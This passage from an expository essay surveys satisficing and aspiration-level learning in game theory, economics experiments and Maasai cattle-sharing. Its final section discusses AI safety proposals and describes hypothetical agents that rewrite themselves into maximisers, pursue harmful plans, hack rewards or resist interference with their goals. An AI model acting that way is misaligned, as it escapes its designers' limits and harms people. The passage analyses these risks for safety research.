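where k lies between 1/N and 1. With two players, ten units and k = 0.6, each player gets 1 if both contribute everything and 0 if neither contributes. If only one contributes everything, that player gets −0.25 and the other gets 1.25. A player always gains by contributing less, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Their satisficing procedure later became known as the S-algorithm. A player repeats its contribution if the payoff reached its aspiration level, and otherwise picks one of the M + 1 possible contributions at random. Either way, it then adjusts its level, with an h of perhaps 0.01.

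In one example, the two players start with aspiration levels of 1.5 and 2.0, which no outcome can satisfy. They choose their contributions at random, and their levels fall. Eventually an outcome satisfies one player, usually at the other's expense, but this doesn't last long because the dissatisfied player keeps changing its contribution. The search ends when they find a combination that satisfies both. If both levels start high and fall slowly, that combination is likely to be full contribution, because few others give both players a high payoff.

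Stimpson and Goodrich ran 500 games for each setting. Two players earned high average payoffs, which declined only gradually as the number of units rose to 20. They sometimes missed full contribution, but mostly settled close to it. Performance fell much further with more players. With ten players and a moderate number of units, the average payoff approached 0.5, halfway between no contributions and full contribution. The search is much harder with more players because ten players with six possible contributions each have more than 60 million combinations, and their aspiration levels keep falling while they search.

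For comparison, they tested Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns to estimate how much each action will earn in the long run. The Q-learners usually ended up contributing nothing and only occasionally learned to cooperate.

An agent that lowers its demands might seem easy to exploit. Suppose every other player contributes nothing. A satisficer then gets 0 if it also contributes nothing, and less than 0 if it contributes anything. As its level falls past 0, there is a period in which only contributing nothing satisfies it. If it happens to try this during that period, it stops there for good. Stimpson and Goodrich show that the period lasts at least

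T = ln(1 − 1/M) / ln(1 − h) − 1

rounds, and that the probability of learning to contribute nothing is at least

1 − (M/(M + 1))ᵀ.

For M = 10, lowering h from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the guaranteed probability from about 59 per cent to over 99.99 per cent, but the player then takes about ten times as long to settle.

The proof requires the player to start with an aspiration level of at least 0. If the satisficer in the two-player example starts at −0.3 and happens to contribute everything, its payoff of −0.25 exceeds that level, so it keeps contributing to a partner who contributes nothing. Stimpson and Goodrich also acknowledge that several clever opponents acting together could manipulate a satisficer.

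The agent lowers its aspiration level whenever its payoffs fall short of it, whether the cause is another player or bad weather. It doesn't have to know that other players exist. Lowering one's aspirations has been described as a way to show respect for how one's choices affect others, but this reads too much into the procedure.

Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, found that the S-algorithm isn't secure in every game. They call an algorithm secure if its long-run average payoff is almost as high as the best payoff that one fixed action can guarantee, whatever the others do. Once an agent's aspiration level has dropped below that guaranteed payoff, the agent may settle for less. Their successor algorithm, SALT, counters this by occasionally resetting its aspiration level and learning to move it towards payoffs that have been high. They prove that SALT is secure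 in every game with finitely many actions and fixed payoffs, and report that it also reaches nearly efficient outcomes against copies of itself in most of these games.

### Haggling without a fixed standard

A forum post on AI alignment, *infra bayesian haggling*, proposes another way for demands to fall. Each agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the others will behave and acts on one that implies a high payoff for itself. When the others do something inconsistent with that hypothesis, the agent switches to another, usually one that implies a lower payoff. Its current demand is the payoff implied by its current hypothesis.

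The hypotheses are "infra-Bayesian", meaning they can leave part of the others' behaviour open without assigning probabilities to it. Each guarantees only the worst payoff compatible with it. The last resort is the hypothesis that the others might do anything, which nothing can refute and which guarantees whatever the agent can secure alone.

The post uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one agent defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Both agents begin by hoping to defect against a cooperator. Each finds that the other defects too, tries slightly less ambitious hypotheses, and starts cooperating some of the time. If they lower their demands at a similar rate, they may reach 2 each.

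An agent that lowers its aspiration level slightly faster than the other may end up with less. For example, both might cooperate three quarters of the time, with the more demanding agent defecting against a cooperator in the remaining quarter. The faster agent would then average 1.5 and the more demanding one 2.25. If one agent lowers its aspiration level much faster, according to the post, they will most likely get stuck at 1 each, and both will lose the gains from cooperation.

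The agents must coordinate as well as lower their demands. The post suggests including "password" hypotheses, under which the others will cooperate after a particular sequence of actions for as long as the agent does its part. But two agents must complete compatible passwords at the same time, and they may already have accidentally refuted the useful ones.

The post proves that a single, sufficiently patient agent does at least as well as any true hypothesis it holds guarantees. The agent must be able to recover from its experiments, so the result doesn't cover a partner who defects forever after a single defection. The claims about several such agents are conjectures. One is that they find the best outcome when only one outcome is efficient. Another is that two agents end up either close to an efficient outcome or with one playing its safest strategy and the other its best reply. The researcher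 who originated the idea wrote in a review that for convergence to the proposed equilibria there is "not even a rigorous conjecture at present".

An agent that accepts 2 does so because it has given up its hypotheses about how to get more. It would take 3 if it still thought it could, so these agents are not satisficers in Simon's sense. The reviewer still notes a resemblance to Crandall and Goodrich's later work on aspiration-based learning. In both approaches, players lower their demands until all of them can be met at once.

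### What a satisfied player does next

Most aspiration learners keep their action when satisfied, whether or not it helps anyone. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, simulated this rule on a square grid where each player plays against four neighbours. A cooperator gets 1 from each cooperating neighbour, and a defector gets b, which is more than 1. Nobody gets anything from a defector. Satisfied players keep their strategy, and dissatisfied players consider copying a neighbour. The aspiration level is fixed and applies to the average payoff per neighbour, so a player with a level of 0.2 needs a total of 0.8. Half the players cooperate at the start.

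| Aspiration level | Total needed | Final share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 for any b |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.47 for any b |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 for b up to 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | nearly 1 for b up to 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | none, even if b is only slightly above 1 |

At an aspiration level of 0.2, more than 90 per cent of the players are satisfied, but fewer than half cooperate. One cooperating neighbour is enough to satisfy any player, so almost everyone stops changing strategy soon after the start, and the mix of cooperators and defectors stays roughly as it began. Many of the satisfied players are defectors who exploit cooperators.

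At an aspiration level of 0.6, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours gets 3 and is satisfied. A defector with two gets 2b and is dissatisfied if b is below 1.2. Cooperators in a cluster therefore keep their strategy while the defectors around them start to look for a better one. At 0.8, even three cooperating neighbours are too few, so the clusters break up. Cooperation does best when the level is high enough to dissatisfy the defectors but low enough to satisfy the cooperators.

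Lim and Wittek (2018), in *Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate*, question whether a satisfied player would keep cooperating. With two actions and two states of satisfaction, a player can be in four situations and can respond to each in two ways, which makes 16 possible rules. They look for a rule under which a player acts differently when satisfied than when dissatisfied, and does not give up payoff by cooperating when satisfied. The only rule that meets both conditions is to defect when satisfied and cooperate when dissatisfied.

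The second condition resembles the minimalistic rule, with n as the effort of helping. A satisfied cooperator reasons that it can still meet its aspiration level without that effort, so it defects. But defecting also gives it a higher payoff in this game, so a maximiser would defect too.

Lim and Wittek compare this rule with the ordinary one, under which satisfied players keep their action. They use a large population in which any two players are equally likely to meet. A player who cooperates loses ρ and gives its partner 1. Under the ordinary rule, cooperators never become the majority. This is consistent with the theorems about pairs, because a defector in a large population escapes most of the consequences of its own defection. Under their new rule, cooperators are the majority whenever the aspiration level A exceeds (1 − ρ)/2.

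The majority is less encouraging than it sounds, because the players who cooperate can be the dissatisfied ones. Suppose ρ is 0.1, A is 0.5 and players respond very reliably to whether they are satisfied. Lim and Wittek's approximation then gives a cooperating share of A + ρ/2, or 55 per cent. At that share, defectors average 0.55, which satisfies them, so they keep defecting. Cooperators average only 0.45 and keep cooperating even though they are dissatisfied. Almost everyone cooperates if A is above 0.95, but universal cooperation gives each player only 0.9, so nobody is satisfied.

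A third rule is to cooperate when satisfied and defect when dissatisfied. Lim and Wittek's first condition allows it, but their second excludes it. Of the three rules, it is closest to the benevolent one, because the player helps once its own aspiration level is met. The next table applies all three to Tanabe and Masuda's two-player game, with both players' aspiration levels fixed at 3.

| Satisfied / dissatisfied | After mutual defection | After mutual cooperation | After one player defects alone |
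|---|---|---|---|
| keep action / switch | cooperation, 4 each | cooperation, 4 each | cooperation returns, 4 each |
| defect / cooperate | alternation, averaging 3 each | alternation, averaging 3 each | the same player keeps defecting, 5 and 0 |
| cooperate / defect | defection, 2 each | cooperation, 4 each | they take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 each |

Players who cooperate only when satisfied can maintain cooperation but can't start it, because two players with 2 each will both wait until they have enough before helping. They also can't restore cooperation after a lapse. The first rule ignores the other player but still does better, because dissatisfied players try something new instead of withholding help.

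Random mistakes can rescue a pair from mutual defection, but they can also break up a population of cooperators. Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players*, studied large, well-mixed populations whose members all had the same fixed aspiration level. In one of their examples, matching actions put both players above that level, while mismatched actions leave both below it by a wider margin. Without mistakes, everyone ends up cooperating if more than two thirds did so at the start, and everyone defects if fewer than a third did. In between, the population settles at half cooperating. Once mistakes are frequent enough, it does so from any starting point.

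Most of these models assume that all players influence each other equally. *Cooperation among unequal players with aspiration-driven learning*, by Chen, Zhou and Wang, drops that assumption because earlier research had found that reciprocity promotes cooperation when players are sufficiently equal. Aspiration learning suits this problem because players need only their own information, whereas inferring another player's strategy is difficult even from a complete record of play.

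### Adding a little sympathy

None of the rules so far lets a player respond to what its partner gets. *Aspiration, Sympathy and Minmax Outcome* (Matsui and Cho, 2010) adds such a response to Simon's satisficing by giving players a slight sympathy for their partners, an idea taken from the philosopher David Hume. In the model, members of two equally large groups meet in pairs. Each pair draws a random combination of payoffs, which the two can't change by paying each other. If both agree, they start a relationship. If either refuses, both get a fallback payoff and look for a new partner. Either can leave a relationship later, and it has a small chance of ending even when both are happy with it.

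As that chance approaches zero, almost everyone almost always gets the most equal of the efficient outcomes, without a planner imposing it. This outcome is also best for whoever is worse off, as in Rawls's theory of justice.

Of the six options (10,0), (7,3), (6,8), (4,6), (4,0) and (3,9), this standard selects (6,8), where the worse-off agent gets 6. The benevolent rule with an aspiration level of 4 selects it too. The two standards differ if the agents can take turns between options, which is closer to the continuous range of payoffs in the model. Choosing (6,8) five times for every (10,0) gives each agent an average of about 6.67, and no other mixture is better for the worse-off agent. A benevolent agent that needs only 4 would instead mix (6,8) with (3,9) until it averaged 4 and the other agent averaged about 8.67. The results differ because a benevolent agent gives away everything it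 can above a fixed level, while Matsui and Cho's outcome favours whoever has less.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how slight sympathy can have such a large effect. Suppose farmers meet millers, and all pairs of non-negative payoffs, x for the farmer and y for the miller, are equally likely as long as 2x + y ≤ 12. People without a partner get 0. Each group's aspiration level is its long-run average payoff, including periods without a partner.

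Without sympathy, farmers who aspire to a and millers who aspire to b agree only on combinations in the small triangle above both levels. With s = 12 − 2a − b, an accepted combination exceeds the farmer's level by s/6 on average and the miller's by s/3. These gains have to make up for the time spent alone, when farmers fall short by a and millers by b. Since both groups spend the same share of their time alone and millers gain twice as much from agreements, b must be twice a. As relationships last longer, there is less lost time to make up for, so s shrinks towards zero and the levels approach (3,6). This outcome is efficient but unequal, and it is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains over the fallback.

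Suppose people who would be better off than their partner occasionally accept less than their level, perhaps once in a hundred such offers. A miller who aspires to 6 might then accept (3.5, 4.5). These concessions are rare, but ordinary agreements become even rarer as s shrinks, so concessions eventually account for most relationships. They raise the farmers' average and lower the millers', and each group's aspiration level moves with its average until both levels are close to 4. At (4,4), no possible offer gives a farmer at least 4 and a miller more than the farmer.

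In this version, sympathy leads the miller to accept less than its current aspiration level, rather than to give away a surplus it already has, and its aspiration level then falls to match. The benevolent rule never requires an agent to accept less than its aspiration level, but it also doesn't lower that level, however high it is compared with the other agent's.

The equal outcome depends on measuring both groups' payoffs on the same scale. If a miller's unit counted half as much as a farmer's, (3,6) would already be equal and there would be nothing for sympathy to correct. The Nash bargaining solution doesn't depend on such a comparison, because rescaling one group's payoffs doesn't change which outcome has the highest product.

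## How people treat what they do not need

Matsui and Cho assumed that people feel a slight sympathy for their partners. Economists can test for this by fixing a person's own payoff and letting her decide what somebody else gets. For example, she might choose between (4,6) and (4,0), where she gets 4 either way and the other person gets 6 or nothing.

### The generosity game

Güth, Levati and Ploner (2009), in *Making the World a better Place*, ran this test with 384 students in Jena, Germany. One student in each pair, the proposer, chose how many euros the two would share. She always received €6 and the other student received the rest, which was €1 if she chose a total of €7 and €11 if she chose €17. She gained nothing by choosing a smaller total, because the experimenters kept the difference.

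The range of totals varied between groups. In half of the pairs, the other student could veto the proposal, leaving both with nothing. Each of the six versions had 32 proposers.

| What the other could get | Largest total, no veto | Most equal total, no veto | Largest total, veto | Most equal total, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 to €5 | 65.6% | same choice | 96.9% | same choice |
| €7 to €11 | 46.9% | 25.0% | 62.5% | 15.6% |
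| €1 to €11 | 46.9% | 31.3% | 50.0% | 28.1% |

With the widest range and no veto, 15 of the 32 proposers gave the other student the full €11. Ten chose €6 each, two gave the minimum of €1, and five chose something else. On average the other student got €8.

A proposer who cares only about her own money has no reason to prefer any of these totals. The benevolent rule requires a total of €17. The minimalistic rule allows any of them if n is the proposer's own take, but requires €7 if n is what the pair takes from the experimenters. The ten who split equally followed none of the four rules. They chose the most equal of the acceptable options. That choice is not Pareto efficient, because the other student could have had €5 more without the proposer losing anything.

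Some proposers may have had no preference and picked a total at random. Güth and colleagues compared the choices with simulated random ones and could not rule this out when the other student was to get between €7 and €11. Their test seems too weak, because it compared one small sample with another. If all five totals had been equally likely, six or seven of the 32 proposers would have chosen the largest. Without a veto, 15 did, and the chance of 15 or more doing so at random is below one in a thousand.

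The results in the lowest range are harder to explain. The largest total was also the most equal one, so choosing it was both generous and fair, but 11 of the 32 proposers chose a smaller total when the other student had no veto. Only one did so when there was a veto. Proposers who faced a veto were right to be careful, since half of the students with a veto rejected an offer of €1. In the other two ranges, the veto made no significant difference, so the published version, *An experimental study of the generosity game* (2012), describes generosity as "not always affected" by veto power.

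The available totals also changed how generous people were. With the widest range and no veto, half of the proposers gave the other student €7 or less. If their preferences had been fixed, about half should also have given €7 when that was the lowest amount possible, but only a quarter did. Some people apparently hold back to make the split equal, and give more when an equal split is impossible.

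### When a third person is watching the total

Güth, Pull and colleagues (2010), in *Equity versus Efficiency*, added a third player. Two of the three had fixed payoffs that added up to 12. One of these two, the proposer, chose a total between 12 and 22, and the remaining player got whatever exceeded 12. In some versions both fixed payoffs were 6, so a total of 18 gave everyone 6. In the others the proposer got 9 and the other player with a fixed payoff got 3, or the reverse, so no total could make all three equal. The experiment took place in two economics courses at the University of Tübingen, with 460 students. The analysis covers only the 332 students, including 139 proposers, who answered every control question correctly.

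When all three could have 6, the equal split was the most common choice, and hardly anyone chose the largest total. When equality was impossible, the largest total was the most common choice. This differs from the two-person game, where more proposers chose the largest total than the equal split, though both were available. One possible reason is that a total of 22 leaves two people with less than the third, while in the two-person game only one person has less. A proposer may not mind having 6 while somebody else has 10, but may hesitate to do that to another person. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the students, setting and stakes also differed from those in Jena.

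Some people don't want what is left over. In the versions of the game where the remaining player could refuse his own payoff but not veto the others', 15 of 49 said they would rather have nothing than a payoff of 1, although refusing it helped nobody. An agent that leaves a small remainder for others can't assume they will take it.

### Free help, cheap help and retaliation

The equal splitters in Jena wanted the other person to have no more than they did. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) measured how common this wish is and how it changes when helping costs money or when the other person has already behaved well or badly. They ran 29 small games with 467 people in Barcelona and Berkeley.

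In one game in Berkeley, 26 people each chose whether another person would get $4 or $7.50. The chooser got $4 either way. 69 per cent gave the other person $7.50, and 31 per cent kept the payoffs equal.

In two other versions, the other person moved first and could either settle the outcome or give the chooser the same choice. In one, settling would have given the other person 750 and the chooser nothing. When the other person gave that up, only 6 per cent of choosers held them to 400. In the second version, settling would have given both of them 550, so rejecting it looked like a grab for the 750, and 33 per cent of choosers held the other person to 400. The kind move nearly eliminated the wish for equality, but the selfish one hardly changed the result from the version with no first move, which surprised Charness and Rabin.

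Choosers retaliated more clearly in a game where the other person had refused an outcome worth 1,000 to the chooser and 100 to himself. The chooser then got 125 whatever she did, and could give him either 125 or 75. About a third chose 75, which made the payoffs less equal, so a taste for equality can't explain their choice.

People were less generous when it cost them even a little. When the alternative to (400,400) was (375,750), about half of the choosers gave up 25 so that the other person could have 350 more. An agent makes this trade if it gives the other's payoff more than 25/350, or about 0.07, of the weight it gives its own. So roughly half of these people gave less than that weight to someone who would end up ahead of them. When the other person had first rejected (550,550), the share willing to give up 25 fell to 7 per cent in Barcelona and 18 per cent in Berkeley.

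How much people care about someone else's payoff also depends on who is ahead. Charness and Rabin estimated that people with the higher payoff give the other person's payoff a weight of about 0.42 and their own 0.58, while people with the lower payoff give the other person's almost no weight. These are averages over people who differed a great deal, but they suggest that people share a surplus more readily with those who have less than with those who have more.

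Charness and Rabin also report an experiment by Charness and Grosskopf with 108 choosers. Each received 600 pesetas and could give another person anything from 300 to 1,200. Seventy-four per cent gave the full 1,200, 10 per cent gave 600, and 8 per cent gave less than 600. In a second choice, 67 per cent gave up 25 pesetas so that the other person could have 575 more. Only 12 per cent gave up 25 pesetas to stop the other person from getting 600 more.

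### Destroying what others have

In these results, a minority reduce another person's payoff for no material gain. Abbink and Sadrieh designed a game to isolate this behaviour in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2008). Forty students at Tilburg University earned money by filling in questionnaires about magazine advertisements. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of a partner's earnings. Destroying the money was free and earned the student nothing. Partners stayed the same throughout and never learned each other's identity.

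In the open version, each student could see exactly how much their partner had destroyed. In the hidden version, a random device also destroyed between nothing and €1.60, so the victim usually could not tell how much of the loss was deliberate. Students destroyed money in 8.5 per cent of decisions in the open version and 39.4 per cent in the hidden one, though in the hidden version they destroyed only about a fifth of what they could have.

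A wish for equality doesn't explain the destruction well. The number of questionnaires varied at random, so a student with only one could expect to be poorer than the partner, but such students didn't destroy noticeably more. In the hidden version, students also didn't respond to how much they had just lost. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that people take pleasure in being nasty. They also mention that students may have expected their partners to destroy money and retaliated in advance. The 39.4 per cent is a share of decisions, so it doesn't mean that two students in five were spiteful. The sample was small, and destroying money was the only thing students could do to each other.

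In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009), players could pay to reduce the other player's payoff. They played only once, so nobody could retaliate. Players destroyed more when there was a chance that the money would disappear anyway.

### Why a fixed payoff is not an aspiration level

The experimenters in these studies set the fixed payoff. A student who got €6 in Jena had not decided that €6 was enough, and would presumably have taken €7. So the generosity game shows how people choose when every option pays them the same, but not whether they would turn down more for themselves. The search experiments described earlier don't show this either.

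The difference matters most for predicting what people do with a surplus they already hold. A proposer in Jena gave away the experimenters' money, but someone with an aspiration level of 6 and a payoff of 10 would have to give up 4 of her own. If her utility is capped at 6, the two situations are the same to her. Otherwise, the nearest evidence is the choice that required giving up 25 units, which about half refused to do even though the other person would have gained 14 times as much.

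To test the four rules properly, an experimenter would have to learn what people consider enough before offering them choices above that level. Outside the laboratory, people in some communities can more or less agree on what enough is.

### Asking for cattle

The Maasai of East Africa live largely off their herds, and drought, disease or theft can suddenly leave a family with too few animals. Some herders have partners they can ask for help when this happens. The Maasai call this relationship *osotua*, which means "umbilical cord". *Principles of cooperation across systems* gives the rules as "ask only if in need, give if you are asked and able", and compares these partners to old friends who remain dependable even after years without contact.

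A gift between osotua partners creates no debt. *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game* explains that Maasai consider it wrong even to use their verb for "pay" when speaking of such gifts. They also make loans, called *esile*, in which someone who borrows an animal must return one at least as valuable. The word for repayment means untying a knot. A lender may forgive a debt, but may then call the borrower *Pasile*, "one whose debt I have forgiven". This is a mild rebuke, though names of this form are usually compliments. For instance, a man might call his son-in-law "cow giver" to acknowledge the cattle he gave for his bride.

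Researchers call the osotua rules need-based transfers. Suppose a family needs 60 cattle. If a herder has h cattle, he asks for

max(60 − h, 0).

A partner with H cattle can spare max(H − 60, 0), and gives what the herder asks for if he can spare that much.

Suppose a herder whose herd has fallen to 50 asks a partner with 90 for 10 animals and receives them, leaving the herds at 60 and 80. If the partner had only 65, he would not have to give 10, because that would leave him with 55, below the 60 he needs. He could still offer the five he can spare, but the herder would then have only 55 and the partner would have nothing in reserve.

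The request follows the minimalistic rule, because the herder asks for the smallest gift that brings him up to 60 cattle. The donor is a satisficer. He would be better off with 90 cattle than with 80, but he accepts 80 because it is still enough. He doesn't follow the benevolent rule, at least if a larger herd is always better for the person who asks. That rule would have him give 30 and keep 60, leaving the other herder with 80.

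The two halves of the arrangement make up for each other's weaknesses. The partner's obligation to give moves the surplus to those who need it, which restraint alone could not do in the bread market. The donor learns from the request how much the other person needs.

The rule also leaves as many families with enough cattle as any division of the animals could. Each of the two families needs 60. If one is short with h cattle and the other has H, the second family can cover the shortfall whenever they have at least 120 in total, because h + H ≥ 120 means that H − 60 ≥ 60 − h. If they have fewer than 120, no division can give both families enough, but the rule lets a donor who has enough keep at least 60.

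But the donor does give up some protection against a bad year. With 90 cattle, he could lose 30 per cent of his herd and still have 63. With 80, the same loss would leave him with 56, and his partner, who has exactly 60, could not help him until the partner's herd had grown. So the donor isn't satiated like the owner of the bread. He exchanges some of his protection for a partner who may be able to help him later.

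### What the simulations found

The anthropologist Lee Cronk suggested testing these rules in an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which each herder follows fixed rules. In such models, herders start with slightly more cattle than they need. Disasters strike at random, and any herder who stays below the threshold for a set number of rounds, such as two, drops out. A herder who drops out can no longer live by herding but has not necessarily died, since real herders who fell that low might survive by hunting or gathering.

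*Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) describes the first such model, published by Aktipis, Cronk and de Aguiar in 2011. The model paired the herders and compared osotua transfers with two alternatives. In one, nobody gave anything. In the other, herders gave about as often as osotua partners did, but regardless of need. More herds survived under the osotua rules than under either alternative.

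The second comparison is more informative because it separates the number of gifts from their timing. A calculation with invented numbers shows why timing matters so much. Suppose two herders each have 80 cattle and need 60. In a given year, each has an independent one-in-ten chance of losing 30 per cent of his herd, which would leave him with 56.

- Without gifts, each herder has a 10 per cent chance of ending the year with too few cattle.
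- With need-based gifts, a herder who has lost cattle asks for four, and his partner can give them unless he has lost cattle too. Each herder's chance of falling short is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.
- Under that rule, somebody gives four cattle in 18 per cent of years. If one of the two, picked at random, gives four cattle just as often but regardless of need, a herder who has lost cattle receives them only 9 per cent of the time. His chance of falling short is 0.1 × 0.91, or 9.1 per cent.

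The same number of gifts therefore prevents nine tenths of the shortages when they follow need and less than one tenth when they don't.

This result depends on the losses being independent. If the only danger were a drought that struck both herds at once, neither partner could ever help the other, and each would fall short 10 per cent of the time under every rule. Cattle thieves may raid only one herd, but a drought can reach every herd in a region. *Node Survival in Networks under Correlated Attacks* applies the osotua rules to this harder case, in which disasters are linked.

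In their 2016 model, Aktipis and colleagues compared need-based giving with esile, a system in which herders keep accounts and must repay what they receive. They found that need-based giving spread risk more widely, kept more herds alive and left the herders' wealth more equal.

The example of the herder with 60 cattle and his partner with 80 suggests one reason. Suppose thieves take eight cattle from the first herder before either herd has grown. Under osotua rules, he asks his partner for eight more and gets them, which leaves the herds at 60 and 72. Under esile rules, he still owes his partner ten. If his partner refuses to lend again until he repays, he stays at 52 while his partner has 20 more than needed. If his partner insists on repayment, the first herder falls to 42. Keeping accounts protects the lender, but it cuts off help to people who have had two misfortunes in a row.

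Both models show what would happen to herders who always followed the rules, not how often Maasai herders follow them or how many real herds the practice has saved.

In practice, a herder may have several partners. In *Need-based transfers on a network*, Hao, Armbruster and colleagues extended the model from pairs to networks and varied the number of herders, the number of partners each had and the rule for choosing whom to ask. In the invented example, a second partner would reduce a herder's chance of falling short from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent if nobody else was asking the same two partners for help. If others are, the order in which people ask matters, and osotua has no rule for who should come first.

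### False claims of need

The obvious way to cheat under esile is not to repay. Osotua gifts don't have to be repaid, so a cheat has to misrepresent how much he has, either by asking when he has enough or by refusing when he could give.

Suppose a family needs 60 cattle, and a herder with 70 claims to have only 40 and asks for 20. His partner has 90 and gives them, so the herds are now 90 and 70. Neither family is short, but the donor can spare only 10 animals instead of 30. If another of the donor's partners then falls to 45 and needs 15, the donor can't cover the request. The lie therefore harms someone who had no part in it. Lying to get a gift is also more tempting than lying to get a loan, because a borrower would have to return the cattle.

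One safeguard is that others can check a claim of need. According to *Node Survival in Networks under Correlated Attacks*, herders ask only up to the verifiable level of their need. A neighbour can count cattle more easily than savings, and will probably have heard about a drought or a raid. This visibility also makes it harder for a donor to hide what he can spare. Students in Tilburg destroyed money almost five times as often when their partner couldn't tell who was responsible, which suggests that people behave worse when they can disguise what they do, though the experiment didn't test lying about need.

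Lying also puts the relationship at risk. In the invented example, a herder with a willing partner falls short in 1 per cent of years and a herder without one in 10 per cent. If the partner discovers a lie and stops giving, the liar has gained some cattle once but is ten times as likely to fall short in every later year. That risk deters him only if he expects to be found out and can't easily find a new partner.

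Partners also have to agree on what a family needs. If a herder's idea of enough moved with his recent experience, as aspiration levels do in the models of learning, someone who had owned 90 cattle for years would come to see 90 as his minimum. He would have nothing to spare, and after losing ten he could honestly ask for help. Osotua depends on a threshold that good years don't raise. Earlier research had found a herd size below which households were unlikely to escape poverty. *No Magic Number* (Moritz, Hamilton and colleagues, 2017) examined that idea with another agent-based model, and as its title suggests, a single figure may not fit every household. A less definite threshold gives people more room to exaggerate their need without quite lying.

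A request also depends on what each partner believes about the other. A herder who isn't sure his partner accepts the same rules may hesitate to ask, and a donor who suspects others ask too freely may hesitate to give. *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game* tested part of this in the laboratory. Players pooled their risks more when they had common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

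## Artificial agents with aspiration levels

The designers of an artificial agent can write an aspiration level directly into its program, whereas a Maasai herder's idea of enough depends on custom and on what his neighbours can see. Some AI safety researchers have hoped that an agent with an aspiration level would be safer than one that maximises.

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) worry about maximising because it is hard to state everything that matters. If an objective leaves something out, the agent may gain by sacrificing it, and a more capable agent can sacrifice more. They mention two familiar forms of the problem. In reward hacking, an agent scores well in a way nobody intended. Goodhart's law says that a measure becomes unreliable once somebody optimises it. An agent that needs only a fixed amount,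 such as 4 units, has less reason to go to such extremes.

### The satisficer that rewrites itself

Stuart Armstrong described the attraction of satisficing in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), before arguing against it. He imagined an agent that values paperclips and accepts an expected total of nine. It can stop once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. A maximiser with unbounded utility would go on making paperclips, and one with capped utility would keep recounting those it had, because each recount makes it slightly more certain.

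But a sufficiently capable agent may be able to change its own program. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclips, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So unless other agents punish maximisers, turning into one can't lower the expected total:

E[paperclips | maximiser] ≥ E[paperclips | satisficer].

Becoming a maximiser is therefore an easy way for the agent to reach its target.

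The post's title is stronger than this argument supports. Suppose the agent expects 9.5 paperclips if it stays as it is and 50 if it rewrites itself. Both exceed the target of 9, so the bare satisficing rule permits either choice and gives the agent no reason to want the change. The danger is greatest when the target is hard to reach. If the agent expects only 8.5 paperclips as it is and has no other way to improve, it has to rewrite itself.

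### One paperclip, many plans

By 2015 Armstrong had concluded that the real problem was that a target leaves most of a satisficer's behaviour undefined. In his example, an agent needs an expected utility of only 0.5 and has one minute. It can meet this target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip.

Any plan that gets the button pressed reaches the agent's target, so it belongs to the acceptable set. The agent could simply press the button. It could also write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction first, or send out a helper to turn the universe into cream cheese before pressing it. It could turn itself into a paperclip maximiser, which would press the button and carry on making paperclips. It could even adopt some unrelated goal, since for almost any goal, either an agent pursuing it or an agent pursuing its exact opposite would press the button.

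Under the bare satisficing rule, the agent may take any of these plans, so its effect on everyone else can range from nothing to their deaths. Armstrong concluded that designers have to deliberately add any restraint they want. Slowing the search doesn't add that restraint. A commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* observed that most proposed satisficers are optimisation procedures with a different stopping condition, so they may share the faults of optimisers. For example, a program that looks for ways to make as many paperclips as possible, and halts at the first plan that makes one, starts with the same plans a maximiser would consider.

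### An agent that hardly affects anyone

*Defining a limited satisficer* lists the properties that Armstrong thought a safe satisficer should have. He describes them from the point of view of some other agent that maximises a different goal. That agent should find that:

- it would gain little by changing the satisficer's goal to its own;
- it would gain little from a deal in which the two adjust their goals;
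- it learns little about the future from knowing whether the satisficer exists;
- it can expect to achieve about as much whether or not the satisficer exists.

The satisficer also shouldn't do much to help an agent that maximises the satisficer's goal, or to resist one that minimises it. It shouldn't cause large effects for small gains either.

An ordinary satisficer fails the condition about resistance. If somebody keeps destroying its paperclips, it will use everything it has to get back to its target, just as two radio links with unreachable targets keep raising their power. Because it holds back only while the target is easy to reach, Armstrong wanted the threshold to depend on how hard the goal turns out to be, as it does when people decide what would be good enough. To find out whether an agent does no harm only because harm takes effort, he also suggested giving it imaginary destructive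 powers that it could use effortlessly and checking whether it would use them.

Armstrong's conditions rule out help as well as harm. An agent that chooses (6,8) breaks the fourth condition if its neighbour would have nothing without it, because it then makes a large difference to what the neighbour achieves. A limited satisficer comes close to following the minimalistic rule, where n is its effect on other agents' goals. A benevolent agent is supposed to have such effects, so designers who want an agent to share its surplus can't also require that its existence make no difference to anyone.

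Armstrong added, without explanation, that trade between satisficers might be "sub-Pareto", meaning not Pareto efficient. The following example shows how. Suppose A has six loaves and B has six bundles of firewood. A gets 1 unit of utility from each loaf and 2 from each bundle, while B gets 2 from each loaf and 1 from each bundle. Each has a utility of 6 without trading and would have 12 if they swapped everything. The table shows what can happen if they trade only as much as they need to reach their aspiration levels.

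| A's aspiration level | B's aspiration level | Trade | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | none | 6, 6 |
| 8 | 8 | two loaves for two bundles | 8, 8 |
| 8 | 5 | B gives one bundle for nothing | 8, 5 |
| 12 | 12 | everything | 12, 12 |

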